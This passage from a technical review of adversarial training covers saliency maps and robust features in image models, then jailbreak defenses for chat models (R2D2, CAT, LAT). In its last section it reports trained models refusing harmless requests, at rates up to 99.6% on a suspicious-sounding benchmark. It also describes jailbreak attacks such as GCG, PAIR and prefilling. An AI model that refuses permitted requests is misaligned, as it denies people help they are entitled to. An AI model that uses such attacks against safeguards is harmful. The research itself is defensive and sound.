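The maps kept getting sparser as the budget grew, but their DiffROAR scores peaked at the smallest budget and then fell almost to the standard model's level. So sparsity is a poor guide to how informative a map is, and a larger budget can reduce both accuracy and the value of the explanation.

They also used artificial pictures in which they knew which regions distinguished the classes. This provides better evidence than natural photographs can. With ordinary training, 16% of the pixels that the map highlighted were in those regions, and the map highlighted 44% of the pixels in them. With adversarial training based on the ℓ1 penalty, the figures rose to 31% and 65%, but more than two thirds of the highlighted pixels were still outside the distinguishing regions.

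A map should also stay the same when nothing important has changed. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps more stable when they added random noise to the picture. But their measure of output stability, which relates changes in the map to changes in the class scores, got worse on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. This may be partly because robust models' scores should change less under noise, so the same change in the map gives a worse result.

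Bhusal and colleagues then blurred the network's internal feature maps slightly during adversarial training. This improved output stability on Fashion-MNIST, from 13.12 to 11.77, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. Participants in a 65-person study found the resulting maps more sufficient and trustworthy. Their ratings are evidence that the maps are convincing, not that they are correct, and a convincing but wrong map may do more harm than a noisy one.

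### How much accuracy a clearer map costs

The trade-off Kim and colleagues found is less severe at small budgets. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked them with ten-step PGD.

| Training ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
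|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even with a training budget of 1/255, the gradients looked aligned with the pictures, and clean accuracy was no lower than with ordinary training. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the alignment by eye, so the table doesn't measure how much of the visual improvement a small budget provides. But a clean-looking map is no evidence of robustness at the usual budget of 8/255, where this model failed on more than 95% of pictures.

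Classification accuracy fell more when the task was telling bird species apart. The maps were also used to draw a box around each bird, which counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by more than half, measured as shared area divided by combined area. A standard ResNet-50 got 60.4% of the boxes right. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 raised this to 77.9% and lowered classification accuracy from 81.1% to 78.7%. At ε = 2, the share of correct boxes fell to 69.9% and classification accuracy to 70.0%. Small differences between similar species are probably among the first details a model loses as ε grows.

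A budget well below the usual one is therefore the sensible starting point for someone who wants clearer maps and doesn't expect attacks. Gong and colleagues' smallest budget even raised clean accuracy by 1.4 points, though a difference that small needs repeated runs to confirm it.

### Comparison with human gaze

Comparing saliency maps with records of where people look tests alignment more objectively than judging the maps by eye. Gong and colleagues used a dataset of 200 bird species that records where experts looked while classifying the pictures. They compared the top 5% of pixels in each model's saliency map with the top 5% in the gaze map. Two random selections would overlap by about 5%.

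| Training ε | Overlap, plain ℓ2 penalty | Overlap, gaze-weighted penalty | Accuracy, gaze-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.42% | 33.42% | 67.58% |
| 0.1 | 32.92% | 35.07% | 67.50% |
| 0.5 | 33.52% | 38.74% | 66.56% |
| 1.0 | 34.22% | 42.63% | 66.65% |
| 5.0 | 31.83% | 50.62% | 64.99% |

With the plain penalty, the overlap hardly changed, including for the top 10% of pixels, where it was 41.81% without adversarial training, 42.05% at ε = 1 and 39.84% at ε = 5. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial training automatically makes a model rely on the parts of an image that people look at.

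But the experiment penalised the squared Euclidean length of the attack's perturbation instead of using ordinary ℓ∞ training. Training this way amounts to penalising the squared length of the gradient. The ℓ1 argument predicts no extra sparsity in this setting, so the result can't refute it. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on the standard ℓ∞ models, though it would be useful.

The gaze-weighted version used the experts' gaze maps in training to reduce the gradient where they hadn't looked. Overlap rose by 17 points and accuracy fell by less than 3. Developers can therefore train a model to produce maps that match human attention, but the match is then weak evidence that the model reasons as the experts do. The experts mostly looked at a particular part of the bird, such as the head, while the original maps covered the whole body. If feathers on the wing also identify the species,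 a faithful map should highlight them whether or not the experts looked there.

### Aligned gradients without adversarial training

Other methods also produce aligned gradients. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and combines the results. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeatedly changed a picture along a smoothed network's gradient to raise the score of another class. The picture came to resemble that class, as it does with an adversarially trained network but not with a standard one.

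Researchers use the term "perceptually-aligned gradients" for three different findings, as Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) point out in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others. The first is that robust models' gradients highlight relevant features, the second is that following those gradients can generate pictures, and the third is that averaging gradients over noisy copies of a picture, a method called SmoothGrad, gives sharper maps.

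Their explanation starts from the idea that realistic pictures form a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. Some changes to a picture stay on this surface, such as altering the shape of an ear, and others leave it, such as adding static. They prove that, for very small random changes, the off-surface share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the variation in the model's output that off-surface changes cause. If the gradient's parts have lengths 3 along the surface and 1 off it, both shares are 1/10.

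The theorem is close to a restatement, since the gradient determines the effect of tiny changes. The reason robust training should flatten the output mainly off the surface is more informative. A penalty on sensitivity applies in every direction, but the training pictures lie on the surface, and the model has to respond to some changes there to label them correctly. It can be insensitive to changes off the surface with little loss. Srinivas and colleagues found this pattern with adversarial training, randomised smoothing and a gradient penalty, and it correlated well with how closely a model's gradients matched those of a generative model.

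Kim and colleagues had reached a similar view by measuring how far adversarial examples lay from the pictures a generative network could reproduce. The examples lay closer to these pictures for robust models, and closest for those trained against the strongest attacks. But Srinivas and colleagues identify a regime of excessive robustness, so we shouldn't expect alignment to keep improving as ε increases. In the skin-lesion study, too, the maps became noisier again at the largest budget.

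Aligned gradients may be a cause of robustness as well as a result of it. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients, which made them considerably more robust to attacks.

Adversarial training may still produce clearer maps than the alternatives. Gong and colleagues found that training on images with random noise gave less clean maps, and that adding the gradient penalties directly to the ordinary loss did not produce structured maps. They attribute the second result to the difficulty of optimising such a loss. The failure of the direct penalty is a problem for the simple first-order account, in which it is nearly equivalent to adversarial training.

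### Testing a clean-looking map

A clean gradient map shows that small changes to the bright pixels would affect the model's score for that picture more than small changes elsewhere. It doesn't show that the prediction is correct or that the dark pixels are irrelevant. It also explains only the model it came from, so a developer who trains a robust copy to get clearer maps can't use them to explain the standard model in service, which may rely on different features.

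In the skin-lesion study, the robust model's maps mostly highlighted the lesion, but some highlighted hairs or dark regions. Margeloiu and colleagues treat these as failures of the maps. But the maps could equally be accurate and the model could be relying on hairs, which would be a serious fault in the classifier. Only an experiment on the model can distinguish the two cases, such as digitally removing the hairs and checking whether the prediction changes.

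The general test that needs the least compute is to randomise the network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and redraw the map each time. If the map barely changes, it depends on the picture and not on what the model learned. Gong and colleagues' maps passed, since they grew less and less like the originals and ended up blank. Their second check, retraining on random labels, was less informative because the adversarially trained network gave every picture the same prediction, so its gradients were bound to be zero.

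The next step is a deletion test on the deployed model, which measures how much the class score falls when the map's top 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels are replaced with blurred or filled-in content. The test should be repeated with random pixels, with a plain disc in the centre of the picture and with the map from a different picture. Most photographs have their subject near the middle, so a map adds little if deleting its top pixels doesn't lower the score more than deleting the disc. Several kinds of filling are worth trying, because the model may react to the filling itself. If the score hardly falls on a picture where the map looks convincing, the reason may be saturation, as in the one-pixel example, and integrated gradients should be tried before the explanation is abandoned.

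A map that passes should then be redrawn with slight noise added to the picture, and again for a second model trained from a different random start. If the two models' maps differ greatly, neither should be presented as the reason the picture belongs to its class. Both maps may still be correct, since the models may have learned different features.

Developers can leave retraining tests until later, because planting a known cue is usually a better use of the compute. DiffROAR, as Gong and colleagues ran it, needs 54 newly trained networks for each model, one for each combination of nine removal levels, two rankings and three random starts. To plant the cue, the developer adds a small coloured mark to most training pictures of one class, trains a copy of the model on them, and confirms that moving the mark changes the copy's predictions. The copy's maps should then highlight the mark. If they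 highlight the object instead, maps made in the same way can't be relied on to reveal a shortcut in the real model.

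## Examining the internal features of robust models

Input gradients show which pixels affect a network's decision, but not how the network gets from those pixels to a label. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) wrote that the internal workings of robust networks seem closer to human intuition, but they treated this as unconfirmed. The evidence is still mixed. Compared with a standard network, a robust network's features produce images that are easier to recognise, but many of its neurons detect simpler things, and researchers disagree about whether its features overlap less.

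### Rebuilding a picture from its representation

An image classifier's last layer calculates the class scores from a list of numbers called the representation, which the layer before it produces. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these numbers. Representation inversion tests what they capture by searching for a picture that produces a given list. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, started from one picture, x₁, and changed it to match the representation of an unrelated picture, x₂:

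$$\min_{\delta}\ \big\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\big\|_2$$

R(x) is the representation of x, and δ can be large. The experiments compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3, or about 2/255 per pixel value if spread evenly. On nine broad categories taken from ImageNet, such as dogs and insects, clean accuracy was 98.01% for the standard network and 92.39% for the robust one. On the full ImageNet, it was 76.13% and 57.90%.

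With the standard network, the search often ended at a picture that still looked like x₁, although its representation nearly matched that of x₂. With the robust network, the result looked like x₂, even when the search started from random noise or x₂ came from a class that wasn't in the training data. Engstrom and colleagues then limited the size of δ. A small change to the picture could make the standard network's representation match the target, but the robust network required a change much larger than the ε used in training.

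Pictures with similar representations are more likely to look alike if the network is robust. But inversion, which rebuilds a picture from its representation, reveals little about individual neurons because it depends only on distances between representations. Rotating the representation so that every neuron became a mixture of the old ones would change neither those distances nor the rebuilt pictures.

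### Visualising single features

Feature visualisation starts from a photograph or noise and follows the gradient to change the image so that one number in the network's representation becomes as large as possible. In a standard network, the resulting image is usually meaningless to people. Researchers can improve it by adding rules, such as randomly shifting the image during the search, but then it's hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the rules.

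Engstrom and colleagues gradually altered pictures to increase a single number in a robust network's internal representation. This produced recognisable patterns without any added rules to make the pictures look natural. Increasing the same number gave the same kind of pattern from different starting pictures, and the pattern also appeared in the test pictures that activated that number most. By stopping the process early, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph.

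These results are mostly example pictures, with no ratings from independent viewers. They also overlap with the earlier finding that following a robust network's gradients can generate pictures. Feature visualisation is in effect an adversarial attack on one neuron. In a standard network, it can exploit the neuron's sensitivity to static, even if the neuron responds to something sensible in ordinary photographs. A meaningless visualisation is therefore weak evidence that the neuron is meaningless.

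### What robust neurons detect

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared the channels in standard and robust versions of three networks, again using ℓ2 attacks with ε = 3. A channel is one detector that a convolutional network applies at every position in the picture. Each arrow in the table goes from the standard network to the robust one.

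| Measure | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.52% → 39.83% | 69.78% → 43.57% | 76.13% → 57.90% |
| Decisions based on shape | 26.39% → 65.32% | 25.08% → 65.56% | 22.20% → 70.36% |
| Roughness of the filters | 110.20 → 63.59 | 36.53 → 22.79 | 18.35 → 19.96 |
| Channels that shifted to colours or textures | about 11% | 15% | 10% |

The second row comes from pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. It gives the share of decisions that matched the outline rather than the texture, excluding pictures where the network chose neither. The third row measures how sharply neighbouring weights in a filter differ. Smoother filters let less pixel noise through, which probably helps against attacks, but the ResNet-50's filters became slightly rougher on average, so smoothness can't be the whole explanation.

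The last row uses Network Dissection, which compares the regions where a channel is active with regions that people have labelled. Each channel is labelled with the concept, out of about 1,400, that best matches its active regions. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, and reduced the number of object detectors by 20%. AlexNet lost 30 dog detectors and gained 40 sky detectors. Channels in robust models also responded to fewer concepts on average, 22.43 compared with 26.07 in standard models.

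Robust networks rely more on shape even though they have more texture detectors. To investigate why, Chen and colleagues switched off one channel at a time and counted how many decisions changed. In the standard AlexNet, the texture channels mattered almost twice as much for decisions based on texture as for those based on shape. In the robust AlexNet, they mattered about equally for both. A channel labelled "texture" may therefore be a general detector of edges or simple patterns, which the network can combine into an outline.

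### Are simpler features easier to understand?

A detector for blue areas is easier to describe than one for dogs, but that doesn't make the network's decisions easier to explain. If fewer channels detect dogs directly, the network has to recognise a dog from a combination of simpler channels, and a person has to understand the combination. A channel that responds to 22 concepts is also far from having a single meaning.

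This seems to conflict with the recognisable features that Engstrom and colleagues found. Both groups report 57.90% clean accuracy for their robust ResNet-50 and used similar training settings, so the difference probably comes from what they measured. Engstrom and colleagues generated pictures from the final representation, while the other group labelled channels in the convolutional layers before it. Network Dissection can also miss a clear feature that isn't on its list of concepts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) adds that matching a human concept isn't always the same as being interpretable.

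The 2026 paper describes a more direct test, in which people see some pictures that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) used this test on 720 features from nine networks. It found no interpretability benefit from larger models or datasets, and called for training methods aimed at interpretability. A fair test of adversarial training would compare results for standard and robust versions of the same network.

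Another approach is to measure circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a particular task. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used adversarial training to test whether simpler representations go with smaller circuits. It reports that they do not always, and that the result depends on a threshold. Simple features therefore do not by themselves show that the computation is small enough for a person to follow.

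### More features than neurons

Another explanation for why robust networks seem easier to interpret involves superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a network could store three features in two neurons by placing the features' directions 120 degrees apart.

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
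| Stripes | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in the table, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero. A picture with only stripes, at strength 1, gives activations of (1, 0). The totals are 1 for stripes and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The negative totals become zero, so the overlap causes no error.

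Suppose an attacker adds fur and wheels, each at strength 0.2. The activations become (0.8, 0) and the reading for stripes falls to 0.8, although the stripes haven't changed. The readings for fur and wheels are still zero, so the next layer receives no signal that either was added. The first neuron is also hard to interpret, because it responds to all three features.

With many features, these effects can add up. If every direction has length 1 and feature i overlaps with feature j by oᵢⱼ, an attacker who can change the features directly can shift the reading of feature i, before negative values are set to zero, by at most

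$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\sum_{j\neq i}o_{ij}^2}\quad(\ell_2)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}|o_{ij}|\Big)\quad(\ell_\infty)$$

Without overlap, both limits are ε. If 100 other features each overlap with this one by 0.1, the limits are about 1.4ε and 11ε. In ordinary data, few features are present at once and their effects partly cancel, so the network can tolerate the overlap. But an attacker can choose changes whose effects add up, as in the earlier linear classifier with many small weights.

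### Tests in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this link in small networks that compress a list of artificial features and then reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The sum of the squared weights, divided by the number of neurons, estimates how many features the network stores per neuron. This estimate is 1.5 in the example with three features and two neurons.

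As features became rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them in superposition. Their vulnerability to ℓ2 attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per neuron. These attacks had a budget of 10% of the average input's length. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but removing it completely required attacks of 80% of the input's length. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to apply the result to real networks because other theories also explain adversarial examples.

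In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment with 100 features and 20 neurons. They trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs reduced both superposition and vulnerability. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in the standard networks as in the robust ones.

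But the amount of superposition didn't fully predict vulnerability. Networks became less vulnerable when their features were arranged in opposite pairs, and the robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition suggested, so the arrangement of features must matter too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that the attack formula from the toy models doesn't by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

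*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reproduced the reduction in superposition and found that robust toy networks drop more features. In the example, a network that stopped storing wheels could give stripes and fur a neuron each, which would make those neurons easier to read, but it could no longer recognise wheels. If real networks also drop features, some of the gain in clarity comes from the same loss that lowers clean accuracy.

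### Tests in full-size networks

Nobody knows the true features of a real image network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the robust networks' activations more accurately than the standard network's. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, and say they have no other hypothesis.

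Another plausible explanation is that a robust network's activations vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier for an autoencoder to rebuild whether or not the features overlap. Chen and colleagues found smoother activations and a narrower range of concepts, which would fit this. The paper also gives layer widths of 256 to 2,048 for the ResNet-18, but those are the widths of a ResNet-50, so it's unclear which network the results describe.

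In a second test, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351. Superposition predicts this increase, but attacked images also produce unusual activations, which an autoencoder may need more features to reconstruct.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently. They calculated each autoencoder feature's share of the total activation, pᵢ, and turned the shares into a number of effective features:

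$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i},\qquad \psi=\frac{F}{N}$$

N is the number of neurons, and ψ above 1 indicates superposition. F is 4 if four features have equal shares, but about 2.6 if their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, because the network makes little use of three of them. In toy models, this measure correlated strongly with the known amount of superposition (r = 0.94).

Adversarial training often didn't reduce superposition in these experiments, though it always should have if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability. In small networks trained to distinguish two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, the number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original level, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. The change also depended on network width. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes.

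Adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 removed up to half the effective features in the early layers and increased the number in the deepest layers by up to four times. The increase in the deep layers disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features for defence if they have spare capacity and otherwise discard features. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave a ResNet-18 much less spare capacity than CIFAR-10's ten.

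The CIFAR-10 result needs repeating at normal perturbation budgets. Bereska and colleagues trained with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. If these are ℓ∞ budgets on a scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about three times the usual 8/255, and some of the networks may have learned very little.

Fewer effective features don't guarantee that individual neurons are easier to interpret either. In another of their experiments, dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that the networks spread each feature over several neurons, and that this redundancy protected it against the loss of random neurons. That would make individual neurons harder to interpret.

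Adversarial training reduced overlap between features in the toy models, but in larger networks the effect seems to depend on the task, the network's width and the layer. Anyone studying a robust network's features should measure each layer separately and compare it with the same layer in a normally trained copy, using the same autoencoder settings for both. They should also train the autoencoders from several random starts, since the feature count can vary between runs on the same network. Switching off a feature and checking which predictions change is a better test of whether it is meaningful than a clear picture of it.

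## Adversarial training of language models

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer anyway. Adversarial training can make jailbreaks fail more often, but the model may then refuse harmless requests too, or get worse at ordinary tasks such as arithmetic.

The training attack is harder to run on text than on images. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a slight change to the token "dog", so the attacker has to swap or add whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt.

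An image classifier should give each picture its one correct label, while a chat model should refuse a small class of requests and answer everything else. The attack used in training is therefore usually targeted, meaning it searches for a change to a harmful request that makes one particular harmful reply as likely as possible. The model is then trained to refuse the changed request.

### The loss and its utility term

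Most methods use some version of this objective, which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) write out in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_u}\Big[\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{utility}}\Big]$$

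In the first part, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, ŷ is the harmful reply and δ is the change the attack found. The toward term makes the refusal more likely, and the away term makes the harmful reply less likely. The utility term is ordinary training on a separate set of harmless conversations, 𝒟ᵤ.

Without the utility term, a model could do very well on this loss by refusing every prompt. But the term only protects the kinds of conversation that 𝒟ᵤ contains. Ordinary chats probably include few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so training does little to stop the model from refusing them.

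The away term also needs care because it has no lower limit. If the probability of the harmful reply falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the term falls by another 4.6, although the model was already very unlikely to give that reply. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore add cut-offs to the toward and away terms. They also tried a different away term, −log(1 − f(ŷ)), which falls by only about 0.01 in this example, but got much worse results.

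### Searching for tokens: R2D2

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, which runs a token search inside the training loop. The search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest token swaps, tries them and keeps the ones that make the harmful reply more likely. Finding one attack takes about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU for a model with 7 billion weights. To save time, R2D2 keeps old attacks and improves them, an idea it takes from the fast training methods for images:

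1. Keep a pool of 180 attacked prompts.
2. At each training step, pick eight of them and run five GCG steps on each against the current model.
3. Update the model with the toward, away and utility terms.
4. After every 50 training steps, reset 20% of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

The full 500-step run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Searching from scratch for eight new attacks at each step would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours.

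GCG succeeded on 5.9% of harmful requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10. Mazeika and colleagues compare this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and conclude that general performance is preserved. But the two models differ in more than adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

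MT-Bench also did not reveal a serious fault in the R2D2 model. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a dangerous request when they worded it politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands in general. Common multiple-choice tests can hide this fault because testers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation. A model that refuses most requests in a chat can therefore still score well.

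### Perturbing the embeddings: CAT

A language model turns each token into an embedding before processing it. The numbers in an embedding can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. CAT, a method from Xhonneux and colleagues, runs ten attack steps to find a separate perturbation for each token in the prompt, and limits each perturbation to 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. It trains the model with LoRA.

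In these experiments, training models to resist perturbed embeddings also helped them resist real jailbreaks, even though a perturbed embedding usually matches no real token and so nobody could type it. With Zephyr, CAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 10%, compared with 40% for the R2D2 model. PAIR still succeeded often against Phi-3-mini and Mistral after CAT. Fine-tuning another model in the same way but without attacks did not make it more robust, so the perturbations do matter.

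Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only about four models, all variants of one small model. CAPO, a variant of CAT without a utility term, blocked every attack on Phi-3-mini. But the test used only 40 harmful requests, so the result is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%.

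Fu and Wang (2026) further support the idea with a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some real token attacks to the embedding attacks and takes about as long to train as continuous adversarial training (CAT).

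### Perturbing the activations: latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. The hope is that activations in later layers represent concepts more abstract than single words, so one perturbation can stand in for many different jailbreaks. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturb four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 budget, and only at the prompt's token positions. They tested this together with embedding attacks.

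For Llama 3 8B, they replaced the utility term with a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on harmless prompts. This generally worked better than ordinary training on those prompts. The next table compares the result with refusal training, which uses the same kind of data but no attacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last three columns give attack success rates. A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's reply.

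| Model | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 100% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 63.9% | 100% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Embedding attacks and LAT | 61.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

Ordinary refusal training accounts for much of the gain in robustness against GCG and prefilling, but none of the gain against PAIR. Adding LAT's attacks to this training lowers MMLU by about 2.5 points. That loss seems small for the robustness gained, but later tests of LAT found much larger losses.

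### How much compute the continuous methods save

Estimates of R2D2's extra cost vary so widely that no single multiplier is worth quoting alone.

| Comparison | What it counts | Cost of R2D2 relative to the other method |
|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues, with CAPO | Forward and backward passes | 299 times |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, with embedding attacks and LAT | Forward and backward passes | 729 times |
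| Sheshadri and colleagues, with embedding attacks and LAT | GPU-hours | 36 times |
| He and colleagues, with LAT, 8 billion weights | Operations per training step | 22 times |
| He and colleagues, with LAT, 3 billion weights | Operations per training step | 5 times |

Counting passes exaggerates the difference, because a GPU can test many candidate tokens in parallel. The figure of 299 is also based on 2,000 steps of R2D2 training, not the 500 that *HarmBench* describes. The last two rows come from *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tested a version of R2D2 that relies heavily on stored attacks. GPU-hours are probably the best guide for a developer, and a 36-fold reduction is still large.

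CAT and LAT use about the same compute per step. He and colleagues estimate 184.5 trillion floating-point operations for CAT and 167.0 trillion for LAT on a model with 8 billion weights. By the same method, an ordinary training step takes about 25 trillion, so LAT with eight attack steps multiplies the compute by about 7. This is less than the factor of 9 given by the K + 1 formula because LAT's attack only backpropagates gradients as far as the perturbed layer.

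### Conflicting measurements of lost ability

*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. It compares LAT and CAT with its own method, LPA, which applies latent attacks while training a model to agree or disagree with 66 statements about personality. All scores are for Llama 3 8B. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, and the last two columns are attack success rates.

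| Method | Training time | MMLU | GSM8K | MT-Bench | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 63.0% | 75.4% | 7.94 | 27% | 25% |
| LAT | 45–90 min | 61.3% | 45.8% | 7.63 | 0% | 2% |
| CAT | 5–11 h | 60.5% | 67.7% | 6.86 | 1% | 26% |
| LPA | 5–10 min | 61.4% | 73.7% | 7.34 | 0% | 3% |

CAT's longer training time must come mostly from its settings, such as the number of steps, since one step takes about as much compute as in LAT. CAT also gave no protection against PAIR here, as in some of Xhonneux and colleagues' own tests, although those didn't include Llama 3.

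The drop of almost 30 points in maths is hard to reconcile with other measurements. Le and colleagues' MMLU score for LAT exactly matches the one in the original paper by Sheshadri and colleagues, which doesn't report GSM8K. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, 2026) trained their own LAT version of Llama 3 8B and found that average accuracy on GSM8K and two other tests fell from 63.9% to 61.9%. A 30-point drop in GSM8K alone would have lowered that average by about 10 points. A large loss in maths is therefore possible with LAT but apparently not inevitable.

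The results differ even more for Llama 2. Le and colleagues' LAT version scored 1.89 on MT-Bench, down from 6.32. Sheshadri and colleagues' version answered 96.2% of harmless requests and did better than R2D2 on two of three measures of ordinary performance. Different training settings or different instructions to the model could explain this. Le and colleagues ran LAT with a long system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to avoid anything harmful or unethical, which could easily encourage refusals.

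LPA's advantage is also smaller than its paper claims. The paper gives 0.9% as the worst loss of ability, but in its table LPA's MT-Bench score falls by about 8% on Llama 3. On Llama 2, the version of LPA tuned to preserve ability hardly improves robustness, lowering GCG's success rate from 40% to 34%.

### Three different rates of over-refusal

How often Llama 3 8B refuses harmless requests after LAT depends heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 0.2%, Chen and colleagues 38.4%, and Le and colleagues 99.6%.

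Sheshadri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones. The other two groups used OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound suspicious, and Le and colleagues chose its hard subset. That subset and the system prompt may explain much of the gap between 38.4% and 99.6%. The original model refused 9.97% of the requests in Chen and colleagues' test, so the training caused most of the refusals they measured.

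Le and colleagues present LPA's 97.3% refusal rate as better calibrated than LAT's 99.6%, but both models refuse nearly everything on the test, and a user would hardly notice the difference.

OR-Bench overstates how often ordinary users would have harmless requests refused. If 1% of harmless requests resemble those in the test, the 28-point increase that Chen and colleagues measured means about three extra refusals per 1,000 harmless requests. The share could be far higher for a nurse asking about drug overdoses or a security researcher asking about malware.

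### A cheaper method for classifiers

He and colleagues reduce the compute in two ways. First, they attack a smaller copy of the model, made by removing the 25% of neurons in its feed-forward layers that seem least important to the attack. They then apply the perturbation found on the copy to the full model during training. Removing more neurons from the copy makes the defense much weaker. In their tests on a small model, the GCG attack succeeded 33% of the time with a quarter of the neurons removed and 89% of the time with half removed.

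Second, they freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to the activations h at one layer:

$$h' = h+R^{\top}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

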